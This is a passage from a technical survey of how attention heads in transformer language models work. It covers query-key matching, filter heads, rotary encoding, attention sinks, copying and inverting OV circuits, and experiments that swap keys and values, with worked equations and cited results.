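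Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. The terms add up to the score exactly, but only because they include error terms for whatever the autoencoder missed. If the error terms are large, much of the score remains unexplained.

In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Mary Sue, and the text breaks off at a second "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key at the first "Sue". Separately, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query interacts with the same kind of feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. The address of "Sue" thus has at least two independent parts, and one of them describes the preceding token. (A later section covers how such information gets there.)

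To test this kind of explanation, Kamath and colleagues used a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally. They suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where it entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads, leaving the values at "Sally" unchanged. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, because fewer than half as many interventions were needed when they froze the attention of all the remaining heads.

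### A criterion in the query, a description in the key

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, ran one of the clearest tests of the division between queries and keys. They gave Llama-70B a list of objects and then asked, for example, which one was a fruit. Certain middle-layer heads, which they call filter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the item that answers the question.

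The researchers took the queries of these heads from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above every other item. The rate was still 80% when the original prompt's list contained no fruit, so the query must contain the criterion rather than a particular answer. Adding the queries for two categories produced a query for items in either category, and this worked 65% of the time.

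In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues inserted the fruit query, then swapped the fruit's key with an unrelated item's key and left both values in place. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases, or 78%. This repeats the key swap from the two-item memory in a large model, with the same result. The answer depended on where the heads read, not on which item the key originally described. For these heads, then, keys work as addresses and the name of the answer comes from elsewhere, as the causal claim predicts.

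Filter heads also matter for the model's ordinary behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues allowed 79 of them to read only from the text's opening token, accuracy on picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Disabling the filter heads lowered accuracy on counting only to about 90%, so the model must have other ways to count.

The keys that these heads use cover a limited range of properties. The query transfer worked in 86% of cases for object categories, 84% for people's professions, 50% for their nationalities and 4% for rhymes. It also failed almost completely when the question came before the list, because the model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's residual stream. To test this, the researchers gave one item the internal vectors it would have had as the right answer to a different question. The model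 then picked that item, although it fitted neither question. Like the "mosaic" swaps of Qin and colleagues, the transplant changed both keys and values, so it does not show which of them holds the result. But it suggests that the useful part of an item's representation can change from "fruit" to "the item asked for", depending on what the model has already read.

### Isolating one property with contrastive covariances

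QK attribution depends on a good autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only queries, keys and a property to look for. The paper introduces it with an artificial task for a single attention head. Each of 16 source positions has a vector with two hidden properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one of ten labels, the payload. Each property is a string of plus and minus ones. The vector that produces the query contains the same two properties as one of the positions, in a different encoding, and the head must return that position's label.

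To isolate $z_1$, the method pairs each query $q$ with two keys. The key $k^+$ has the same value of $z_1$ as the query, and $k^-$ has a different one. Both have the same randomly chosen $z_2$. Averaging the outer products over many such cases gives two matrices, and the method takes their difference:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^+)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^-)^\top].$$

Lee and colleagues call these averages covariances, although they do not subtract the means first. The contribution of $z_2$ is the same in both and cancels. If $A_1$ and $B_1$ are the matrices that encode $z_1$ on the key side and the query side, what remains is

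$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \left( \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top] \right) A_1^\top W_K^\top,$$

where $z_1'$ is a mismatched value. Suppose $z_1$ has three entries and therefore eight possible values. The first average is the identity matrix. The seven values other than $z_1$ have the mean $-z_1/7$, so the second average is $-1/7$ times the identity if all mismatches are equally likely. The bracket is $8/7$ times the identity, with rank 3. Unless the head's matrices discard part of the property, $\Delta C$ also has rank 3, which is the number of dimensions the property occupies.

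The last step is a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of paired directions:

$$\Delta C = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in query space, each $v_i$ is a direction in key space, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the two are paired. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank by counting how many singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the total.

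The trace of $\Delta C$, the sum of its diagonal entries, has a simple meaning. It is the average amount by which a match raises the unscaled score:

$$\operatorname{tr} \Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q \cdot k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q \cdot k^-] = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot v_i).$$

A pair $u_i$ and $v_i$ contributes to this increase only if the two point in similar directions. If they are perpendicular, the query and the key both vary with the property, but whether they match doesn't change the average score. A large singular value is therefore not enough to show that a head uses the property, and confirming that it does requires an intervention.

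In the artificial task, Lee and colleagues recovered the correct ranks as long as the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. With too few dimensions, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method failed. For the intervention, they swapped only the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention from the original position to the new one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

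The derivation assumes that the keys contain no payload, but it doesn't need this assumption. The labels are random, so they would average out even if every key contained its label. This averaging also prevents the method from detecting labels in the keys. The method finds what queries and keys have in common, so it cannot confirm that keys hold only addresses.

### Categories, order and word identity

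Lee and colleagues then examined Llama 3.1-8B. In one set of prompts, as in the work on filter heads, the model had to find the items of a given category in a list. In the other, the prompt assigned nine objects to boxes named by letters and asked which box held a certain object, such as the jam. The relevant keys are at the box letters, where the heads read the answer. A head could find the right letter in at least two ways: by order, since the jam and its box both come second, or by the word "jam" itself.

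| Property | Matching keys | Mismatching keys | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Items in the category asked about | Items in other categories | 1 for each of five categories |
| Order of mention | Letter of the box with the same place in the order as the object asked about | Letters of the other boxes | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Word identity | Letter of the box with the object asked about | The same letter in a copy of the prompt with another object in its place | Usually 9 or 10 |

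The five categories were fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. The design of the contrast makes a rank of 1 likely for each, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents them simply. If the query for "fruit" hardly varies from prompt to prompt, $\Delta C$ is close to the outer product of that query with the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key, which always has rank 1. The keys could describe fruits in many dimensions without affecting this result.

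The ranks for order and word identity are more informative, because the queries in those experiments varied with the property. With nine places in the order, the contrast could have had a rank of about eight. Its rank was only two or three, which suggests that the places share a few dimensions. The rank for word identity levelled off as the researchers added more objects, so the model does not appear to give each word its own dimension.

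Swapping the category parts of two keys, within a five-dimensional subspace, moved attention from an item of the requested category to one of another category. It did not move all the attention, so the keys must also contain other properties that affect the score. With the boxes, swapping either the order part or the word part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order subspace also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find it. They repeated the experiments on Qwen 3-4B, a model from another developer.

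The method can also show how much of an individual score it explains. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the word subspace and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, each part contributes its own share:

$$q \cdot k_j = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j.$$

In their example, word identity contributed more to the score than order did, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions, and a visible part of the score came from the remainder. The split also depends on which property is removed first, because any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards that property. The researchers removed order first.

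A person has to choose each contrast, so the method can find only properties someone has thought of. The chosen property may also differ from the features the model uses. In the artificial task, some heads treated the coordinates of $z_1$ as independent features, although the researchers had defined $z_1$ as a single property.

### Addresses that earlier layers have to compute

Besides plain facts about the text, such as category, order and word identity, keys can contain conclusions. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A small group of heads read from the tokens of option B and carried the letter to the answer. Their keys contained "correct answer" features, which interacted with query features indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct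 answer" features on option B and adding them to another option, on the key side only, could change the model's answer. Earlier layers therefore have to work out that 1945 is correct before these heads can find it. Part of that computation remained hidden in the error terms.

In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers examined one of these heads across a broad sample of ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was active in settings such as a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained a feature for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. These features differ between settings and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's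 key matrix maps them close together. Its keys are therefore more general than the representations they come from. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single broad function, but they have checked only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

Other heads have several functions that are easy to tell apart. Luger and colleagues describe one that links a newline to the previous newline, the later pieces of a long word to the first, and the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. Its queries and keys both form three separate clusters. When the researchers tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. QK attribution on single examples had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because it paired a feature for the digit 1 with a feature for the other three digits. An attribution explains the score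 for one pair of tokens and may not predict the score for another pair.

Keys can also encode sound. In a poem with lines ending in "dream" and "gleam", another head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head continues repeated text by matching the current token with an earlier copy and reading the token that followed. In this head, a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The QK circuit matched more loosely than in a literal induction head, but the OV circuit copied the line break in the same way. Attention can therefore match rhymes, even though filter heads fail to do so.

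### Relations other than similarity

In the definition of an associative memory, the cue resembles the address. Trained heads are more flexible because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are different matrices, and their product can favour any bilinear relation between two residual stream vectors, including dissimilarity.

Luger and colleagues found a head that attends to the item that does not belong. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a named country, although one was not. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. They then computed average queries for countries and average keys for cities, and subtracted the overall mean from each. The cosine similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own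 cities had a positive similarity, averaging +0.17, so the head's projections reverse the relation. The size of a cosine between a query and a key depends on the choice of basis discussed in the previous section, but its sign does not.

The same head can attend to words that have nothing to do with places. In a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentions the Ivory Coast, it attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia, with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced the Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A key can describe something other than its own token, so maps of attention between words are easy to misread. Luger and colleagues caution that they understand only part of this head, because many of its examples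 in ordinary text do not fit the pattern.

*The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a head in GPT-2 in which the token "dog" attends to other animals in the text but not to itself or to other occurrences of "dog". A simple QK circuit could produce this behaviour. Suppose the residual stream has one coordinate for "animal" and one for each word, and the circuit multiplies a shared "animal" coordinate by 2 and a shared word coordinate by −3. Then "dog" scores 2 with "cat", 0 with "table" and $2 - 3 = -1$ with another "dog", so the closest match gets the lowest score.

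In some heads, how well the query matches the key is itself information the model uses. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in separate prompts whether the colour of a banana is yellow and whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they conflicted. The interaction between yellow and banana raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while red did the opposite. Changing the query from yellow to red was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one given, but they found no clear sign of this. The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18+5=23 and 18+6=23.

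Since "banana" comes before the colour word, its keys and values are identical in the two prompts, so they cannot account for the difference between "Yes" and "No". That difference arises from comparing the query with the key, which determines which group of heads reads. The description of keys as addresses and values as content leaves out the possibility that whether a lookup succeeds can itself be the information the model needs.

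### Finding the directions from the weights

Franco and Crovella avoid both autoencoders and hand-picked contrasts by starting from the head's weights. Their work, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), applies the singular value decomposition to the QK circuit itself:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad s = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_q \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_k).$$

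The score of a head with 64 dimensions is a sum of at most 64 terms, each pairing a direction at the reading position with a direction at the source. These directions don't depend on the basis chosen for queries and keys.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proposes that training aligns the directions with the features a head uses, which the algebra alone does not guarantee. If so, only a few terms should dominate each score. In a small artificial model, this concentration was absent at first and appeared during training.

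In their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella take a head that attends from one token to another and look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this the attention-causal communication problem. To keep the calculation linear, they replace the softmax with relative attention, which is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of all the others.

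In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method by using the actual softmax. They estimated how much each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction contributed to the attention weight, then removed the largest contributions one at a time until the weight fell below a threshold. They called the removed contributions signals. In the tasks they studied, most signals used a single singular direction, and the resulting circuits were about a tenth to three fifths the size of those from the earlier method.

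To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description only has to do reliably better than chance, so the low figure for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, suggests that signals may be harder to interpret in larger models.

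One GPT-2 head copies a name to the end of a sentence. When the sentence says that Jack and Kelly went to the garden and Jack gave a basketball to someone, the model answers "Kelly". The head finds "Kelly" using a signal that marks the second item of a pair. When the recipient comes first in the pair, that signal doesn't help, and the same head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. So the addresses that lead a head to its target can vary with the wording even when the task stays the same.

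### Position and default preferences

Rotary encoding adds the distance between two tokens to the match between their contents. Consider a single pair of coordinates that rotates by $\theta$ per token. If the query and the key have angles $\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_k$ before rotation, a source $n$ tokens back contributes

$$|q|\,|k| \cos(\varphi_q - \varphi_k + n\theta)$$

to the score. Suppose all keys have the same angle, all queries lag behind it by $\theta$, and $\theta$ is 1 radian, the fastest rate in the usual scheme. The cosine is then 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the current one and for the token two back, and −0.42 for the token three back. Such a head reads the previous token whatever the words are.

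*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports heads of this type in Google's Gemma 7B. These heads rely mainly on fast-rotating pairs. Most heads, though, put most of the length of their queries and keys into slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. The slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over 1,000 tokens it turns 0.1 radian, which reduces a perfect match only to 0.995. After about 15,700 tokens it has turned through a right angle, and the match contributes nothing. The researchers prove that such channels cannot stay reliable over long texts, and a version of the encoding without the slowest rotations performed better in models with 2 billion parameters.

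They also argue against the common belief that rotary encoding is useful because it makes attention fade with distance. For any query and any distance, some key makes attention strongest at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance.

Content and position are also hard to separate in a rotary model because the angles $\varphi_q$ and $\varphi_k$ in the formula depend on content and enter the same cosine as the distance. A change of content can therefore shift the distance at which a head attends most strongly. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) introduces an encoding without this interaction. The new encoding did far better than rotary encoding on a test that required finding items by position alone or by content alone, and it lowered perplexity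 in language models with 124 million to 774 million parameters.

Positional matching can be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into smaller components and identifies one query component and one key component whose interaction is strongest between nearby tokens. Removing this interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly.

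Rotary models can represent how far a token is from the start of the text, although the encoding contains only relative distances. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to two causes. Later queries have more positions to divide their attention among. The first token can also attend only to itself, so its residual stream develops independently of the rest of the text, and certain heads in later layers read that stream.

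Default preferences come from constants. Some models add a learned bias to each query and key, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. The score then becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) + \text{terms without } x_j.$$

The terms without $x_j$ are the same for every source and cancel in the softmax, so the key bias has no effect on attention. The remaining term with $b_Q$ raises or lowers a source's score by the same amount for every query.

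Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that query biases can make heads strongly favor one position. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives much attention while contributing little content. In layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2's smallest version, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 0.251. Erasing the first token's identity made almost no difference, so the bias responds to the token's position rather than its identity. Models without query biases also have sinks, so they must produce them in other ways.

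The bias $b$ in QK attribution has a similar role, because it contributes to every query regardless of which features are active. Kamath and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the bias interacts with the "correct answer" features in the multiple-choice keys. Those heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when a question calls for one.

### Competition between positions

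The attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a head gives a score of 12 to names, 8 to pronouns and 0 to everything else. In a text with one pronoun, 20 other words and no name, the pronoun receives 99% of the attention. If a name is added, the name receives 98% and the pronoun less than 2%, although the pronoun's key and score haven't changed. The head follows the rule "read the name if there is one, otherwise the pronoun", but that rule does not appear in the breakdown of either score.

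Kamath and colleagues can compute the breakdown for every position, including the negative terms, but they must still search by hand for the terms that keep attention away from a competitor. Luger and colleagues note that they studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any such rule, and they do not know how often heads use one. Relative attention compares a position with the average of its competitors, which can hide a single strong competitor. The later version by Franco and colleagues accounts for competition by recomputing the full softmax after each removal, but its results depend on a threshold they set by a rule of thumb.

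Several heads may also carry information between the same two features. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that dozens of attention components can contribute to one such connection, each selecting where to read on a different basis. They trained existing models further with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. The remaining connections are much easier to trace, but the extra training changes the model's weights, so an explanation of the sparse model's keys may not hold for the original.

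## What values carry: what a head passes on from the position it reads

A head's OV circuit determines what it passes on from the positions it attends to. Source position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the head's output at position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is a positive scalar, so the match between query and key affects only the length of this vector. Its direction depends on $x_j$ and $W_O W_V$.

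In a head with 64 dimensions, the OV circuit has a rank of at most 64, even if the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. A singular value decomposition shows what gets through:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^\top.$$

For each $r$, the head measures how far $x_j$ extends along $b_r$, multiplies that by $\sigma_r$ and writes the result along $a_r$. Any part of $x_j$ that is perpendicular to all the $b_r$ doesn't affect the output. Two heads that read the same token can therefore pass on entirely different information.

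Kamath and colleagues use this map to follow individual features through a head. If a feature with direction $d_s$ is active at the source, the head's effect on a feature with direction $d_t$ at the reading position is proportional to

$$\alpha_{ij}\; d_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s.$$

When this number is large, the head is copying if the two features have the same meaning and transforming if their meanings differ. The two directions can differ even when a head copies. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name of an Aunt Sally, its heads read a "Sally" feature and write a "say Sally" feature, which later layers use to predict the word.

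### Heads that copy

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a very pure case of copying in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly until a persuasive passage argued for a wrong option. In Llama-3, one head in layer 17 influenced the switch most. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a tetrahedron.

A tetrahedron spans three dimensions, so only three directions of an option's residual stream can affect the choice through this head. The options form four separate clusters along those directions before the head reads them. Sun and colleagues applied the OV circuit to the average vector of each option's tokens, and the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with what the head writes when it picks that option. The head passes on the identity of whichever option it attends to, so it does not work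 out the answer itself.

Other heads copy much more than a choice among four. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer with a trained substitute made of 100,000 features. Each feature moves a single dimension of information along a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns. Features with similar mixtures move different information along the same route, so the size of a group of them indicates how broadly that route copies. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, rather than splitting into small and large as they should have if attention came in two kinds, one narrow and one broad. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

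### Heads that transform

Attention weights are never negative, so when a head reverses a meaning, the reversal has to come from its OV circuit. Kamath and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in French, for the opposite of "petit" (small), and it answered "grand" (large). Features for smallness at "petit" strengthen features for largeness at the end of the prompt, acting through a limited set of heads.

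Suppose, for simplicity, that one direction $u$ stands for size, with positive values for large and negative values for small. A copying head would have the OV circuit $u u^\top$ and an inverting head $-u u^\top$. The residual stream at "petit" has the value −1 along $u$. If the copying heads together add −1 at the end of the prompt and the inverting heads add +3, the sum is +2, and the model outputs "large". If the inverting heads stop attending to "petit", only the −1 remains.

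The real model behaved similarly. The query side of the inverting heads contains "opposite" features, which help direct the heads to the adjective. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, the prediction of "grand" became much weaker, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. Both interventions act on where the heads read, so they confirm that producing the antonym depends on these heads. The evidence that the OV circuit inverts the adjective's meaning comes from the traced influence of "small" features on "large" ones.

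The heads involved in checking whether a banana is yellow also transform what they read. The OV circuits in one group of heads turn features of "banana" into a "plausible property" feature, while those in the other group turn features of the same token into a "discordant statement" feature. Kamath and colleagues do not yet know exactly which features of "banana" these circuits use.

### What a value inherits from earlier layers

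A head in layer 20 reads a vector $x_j$ that 19 earlier layers have added to. A value can therefore carry facts about a token, or about the text before it, that the token alone does not reveal.

Words of several tokens provide a simple test. A model may split the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Because of the causal mask, only the last piece can contain information about the whole word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that raise the probability of the second piece before the model has written the first. Such a head probably carries the whole word. These heads tend to attend to the word's last piece, whereas heads that copy one token at a time attend to the token they are about to copy.

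Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads by replacing its outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the whole-word heads reduced accuracy on lists of translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. Disabling the single-token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate. With 32 of them disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The whole-word heads thus retrieve something from "wing" that is closer to the meaning of "waxwing" than to the letters of "wing".

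Values can also supply knowledge that is nowhere in the text. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier research showing that information about a subject builds up at the last token of its name, in the middle to late layers. Their own experiment tested how much information about a relation, such as "is the child of", comes from that position. They trained probes to distinguish five relations using what attention heads wrote just before the model named the second person or thing. The probes were about 90% accurate in all four models when given each head's full contribution, and about 65% accurate when given only the part that came from the last token of the subject's name, compared with 20% for guessing. The values at the subject's name therefore carry some information about the relation, but the heads collect much of it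 from other tokens.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical design in which several facts share one position. Each subject's vector has one block of coordinates for every relation, so Ann's might have a block for her favourite food and another for her birthplace. Each relation has its own head, whose value matrix extracts the matching block. The heads can therefore all read "Ann" and return different facts, such as a food or a town. The design shows that this arrangement is possible but doesn't show that trained models use it.

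What a head reads may also come from another position. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the established term V-composition for a later head whose value matrix reads what an earlier head wrote. If the first head moves information from position $k$ to $j$ and the second moves it on to $i$, the contribution is

$$\alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{jk}\; W_O^{(2)} W_V^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\, x_k.$$

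The second head attends to $j$, but this part of what it delivers is about $k$.

However, information in the residual stream may never reach the positions that read from it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a given digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. In base 16, for example, the lowest digit of 255 is 15. The textbook method finds the digit at position $D$ by dividing $N$ by $B^D$, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing by $B$. A linear probe at the token for $D$ recovered $N/B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$), as if the model computed this quotient there and passed it on.

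Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at that token with those from a prompt that differed in one number. When that number was $D$, the model gave the new prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. When it was $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed. The answer positions therefore received $D$ from this token, but not the quotient. Much of the quotient was already decodable before training, so the probe had partly detected a by-product of the architecture.

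### Exchanging the keys and values of whole prompts

In their exchange experiment, Dinh and colleagues paired factual and counterfactual prompts that have a similar structure but call for different answers. While each of seven models processed the factual prompt, the researchers replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt. They ended the exchange after the first output token and scored the answer by its first word.

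Exchanging only the values made OLMo 2 give the other prompt's answer in 50% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in up to 90%. Average perplexity hardly rose, so the models gave the wrong answer about as fluently as the right one. Exchanging both keys and values produced the other prompt's answer in 100% of cases in every model. Exchanging only the keys did not make the models switch to the other answer, but they gave the correct one only about 30% to 40% of the time. Dinh and colleagues compare this to forgetting, in which the content is still there but retrieval fails.

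Exchanging both keys and values is almost guaranteed to produce the other prompt's prediction. Suppose the two prompts end in the same token. In the first layer, the last position then has the same residual stream and query in both runs, so with the other prompt's keys and values, its heads produce exactly the other run's output. The feed-forward layer therefore receives the same input as in the other run, and the second layer starts from the same vector. The argument repeats up to the last layer, so the prediction must be the same. If the last tokens differ, the final position retains only the last token's contribution from the original prompt. The 100% result confirms that the exchange worked, but it provides no evidence about how keys and values divide their roles.

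It is also unsurprising that exchanging the keys did not produce the other answer. Keys only determine how a head weights the values, so they cannot bring in a name that the original values do not contain. In the two-item memory, exchanging the keys turned Ann into Pete because the text mentioned both. Similarly structured prompts can also make the exchange a weak test of the keys' role. If the subject is the fifth token in both prompts, the other prompt's keys may direct many heads to the same position as before.

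Exchanging the values provides evidence that they carry what distinguishes the two prompts. But the exchange covers whole layers, so it cannot show whether the decisive values contained the answer itself or only the subject's name, from which later layers could recall the answer. It also does not isolate the values completely, because it gradually changes the queries and keys of later layers unless the experimenter holds them fixed.

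A more precise experiment would fix the attention weights, swap the values of particular heads at particular positions, and use prompts where each possible effect leads to a different answer.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated attention weights from values at a single reading position. Their prompts combined instructions, such as rules for vegan cooking, with a retrieved text that either agreed with the instructions or partly broke them, as a tiramisu recipe with eggs would. Nine models gave a valid answer in 25.7% of cases when the text conflicted with the instructions, and in 78.2% and 72.8% of cases with two kinds of supporting text.

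In four open models, Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred valid to invalid answers near the start of its response. They then recomputed what attention wrote at that point in the conflicting run, taking either the values or the weights from the supporting run:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j^{\text{conflict}}\, v_j^{\text{support}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j^{\text{support}}\, v_j^{\text{conflict}}.$$

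Replacing only the values produced 64.8% to 82.6% of the improvement from replacing both the values and the attention weights, while replacing only the weights produced 8.5% to 15.1%. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because changing both adds an interaction term and later layers do not respond linearly. The effect on the final text was much smaller. When the models continued writing after the intervention, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B.

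Information about the conflict had also spread to values outside the retrieved text. Jiang and colleagues identified directions that distinguished the values' contributions in conflicting runs from those in supporting runs, then removed those directions from new examples. Removing the directions found in the retrieved text improved the preference score by 0.11 to 0.22, while removing those found in the rest of the prompt improved it by 0.63 to 0.95.

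Sun and colleagues found the opposite for the head in Llama-3 that copies the chosen option: most of the effect of persuasion on this head came from a change in where it read. They restored only the head's attention weights to their values without the persuasive passage and left its value vectors unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42.10 percentage points, compared with 47.28 when they restored the head's whole output.

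These findings are compatible because the two experiments compare different kinds of prompts. Sun and colleagues' prompts list the same four options with and without the persuasive passage, so the right content is available in both and only the choice has to change. In the cooking example, the retrieved texts differ, and so do the values computed from them. The relative importance of keys and values therefore depends partly on which prompts are compared. This also applies to Dinh and colleagues' 50% to 90%, which came from prompts about different subjects.

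### Separating values by head and position

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, come closest to the more precise experiment, although they studied a model that reads images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. Each test paired two runs with different images and questions. They designed the pairs so that moving the question, the layout, the chosen panel or the letter from one run to the other would each produce a different answer.

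The researchers ranked all 1,152 heads by their effects on one set of pairs and tested the best ones on 500 new pairs. The two groups that matter here are binding heads, which work at the word for the shape and find the matching panel, and gaze heads, which work at the end of the prompt and read the letter from that panel.

| Heads | Taken from the other run | Resulting answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
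| 32 gaze heads | Queries | This image's letter, from the panel chosen in the other run | 74.0% |
| 32 gaze heads | Values of the image | The other image's letter, from the panel chosen in this run | 93.7% |
| 16 binding heads | Values of the image | No change | 95.4% |

For the gaze heads, the queries determined where they read and the values supplied the letter, as the causal claim predicts. The binding heads read values from the same image, but replacing those values had almost no effect on the answer. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these values carry only a panel's location, which is the same in both images. The binding heads thus pass on a reference to a place, a kind of content the next section examines.

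A further test shows that the gaze heads return a meaning rather than a word. The researchers asked about coloured shapes in English, German, French and Chinese. The gaze heads' outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for the same image in two languages, but only 0.50 for two images in the same language. When the researchers inserted the output from a run with a different image and language, the model named the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases and never answered in the other language. A separate group of heads supplies the language.

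The values of the gaze heads can determine the answer, but the model can also get the letter by another route. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented these heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also read the letter. When they blocked both routes, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

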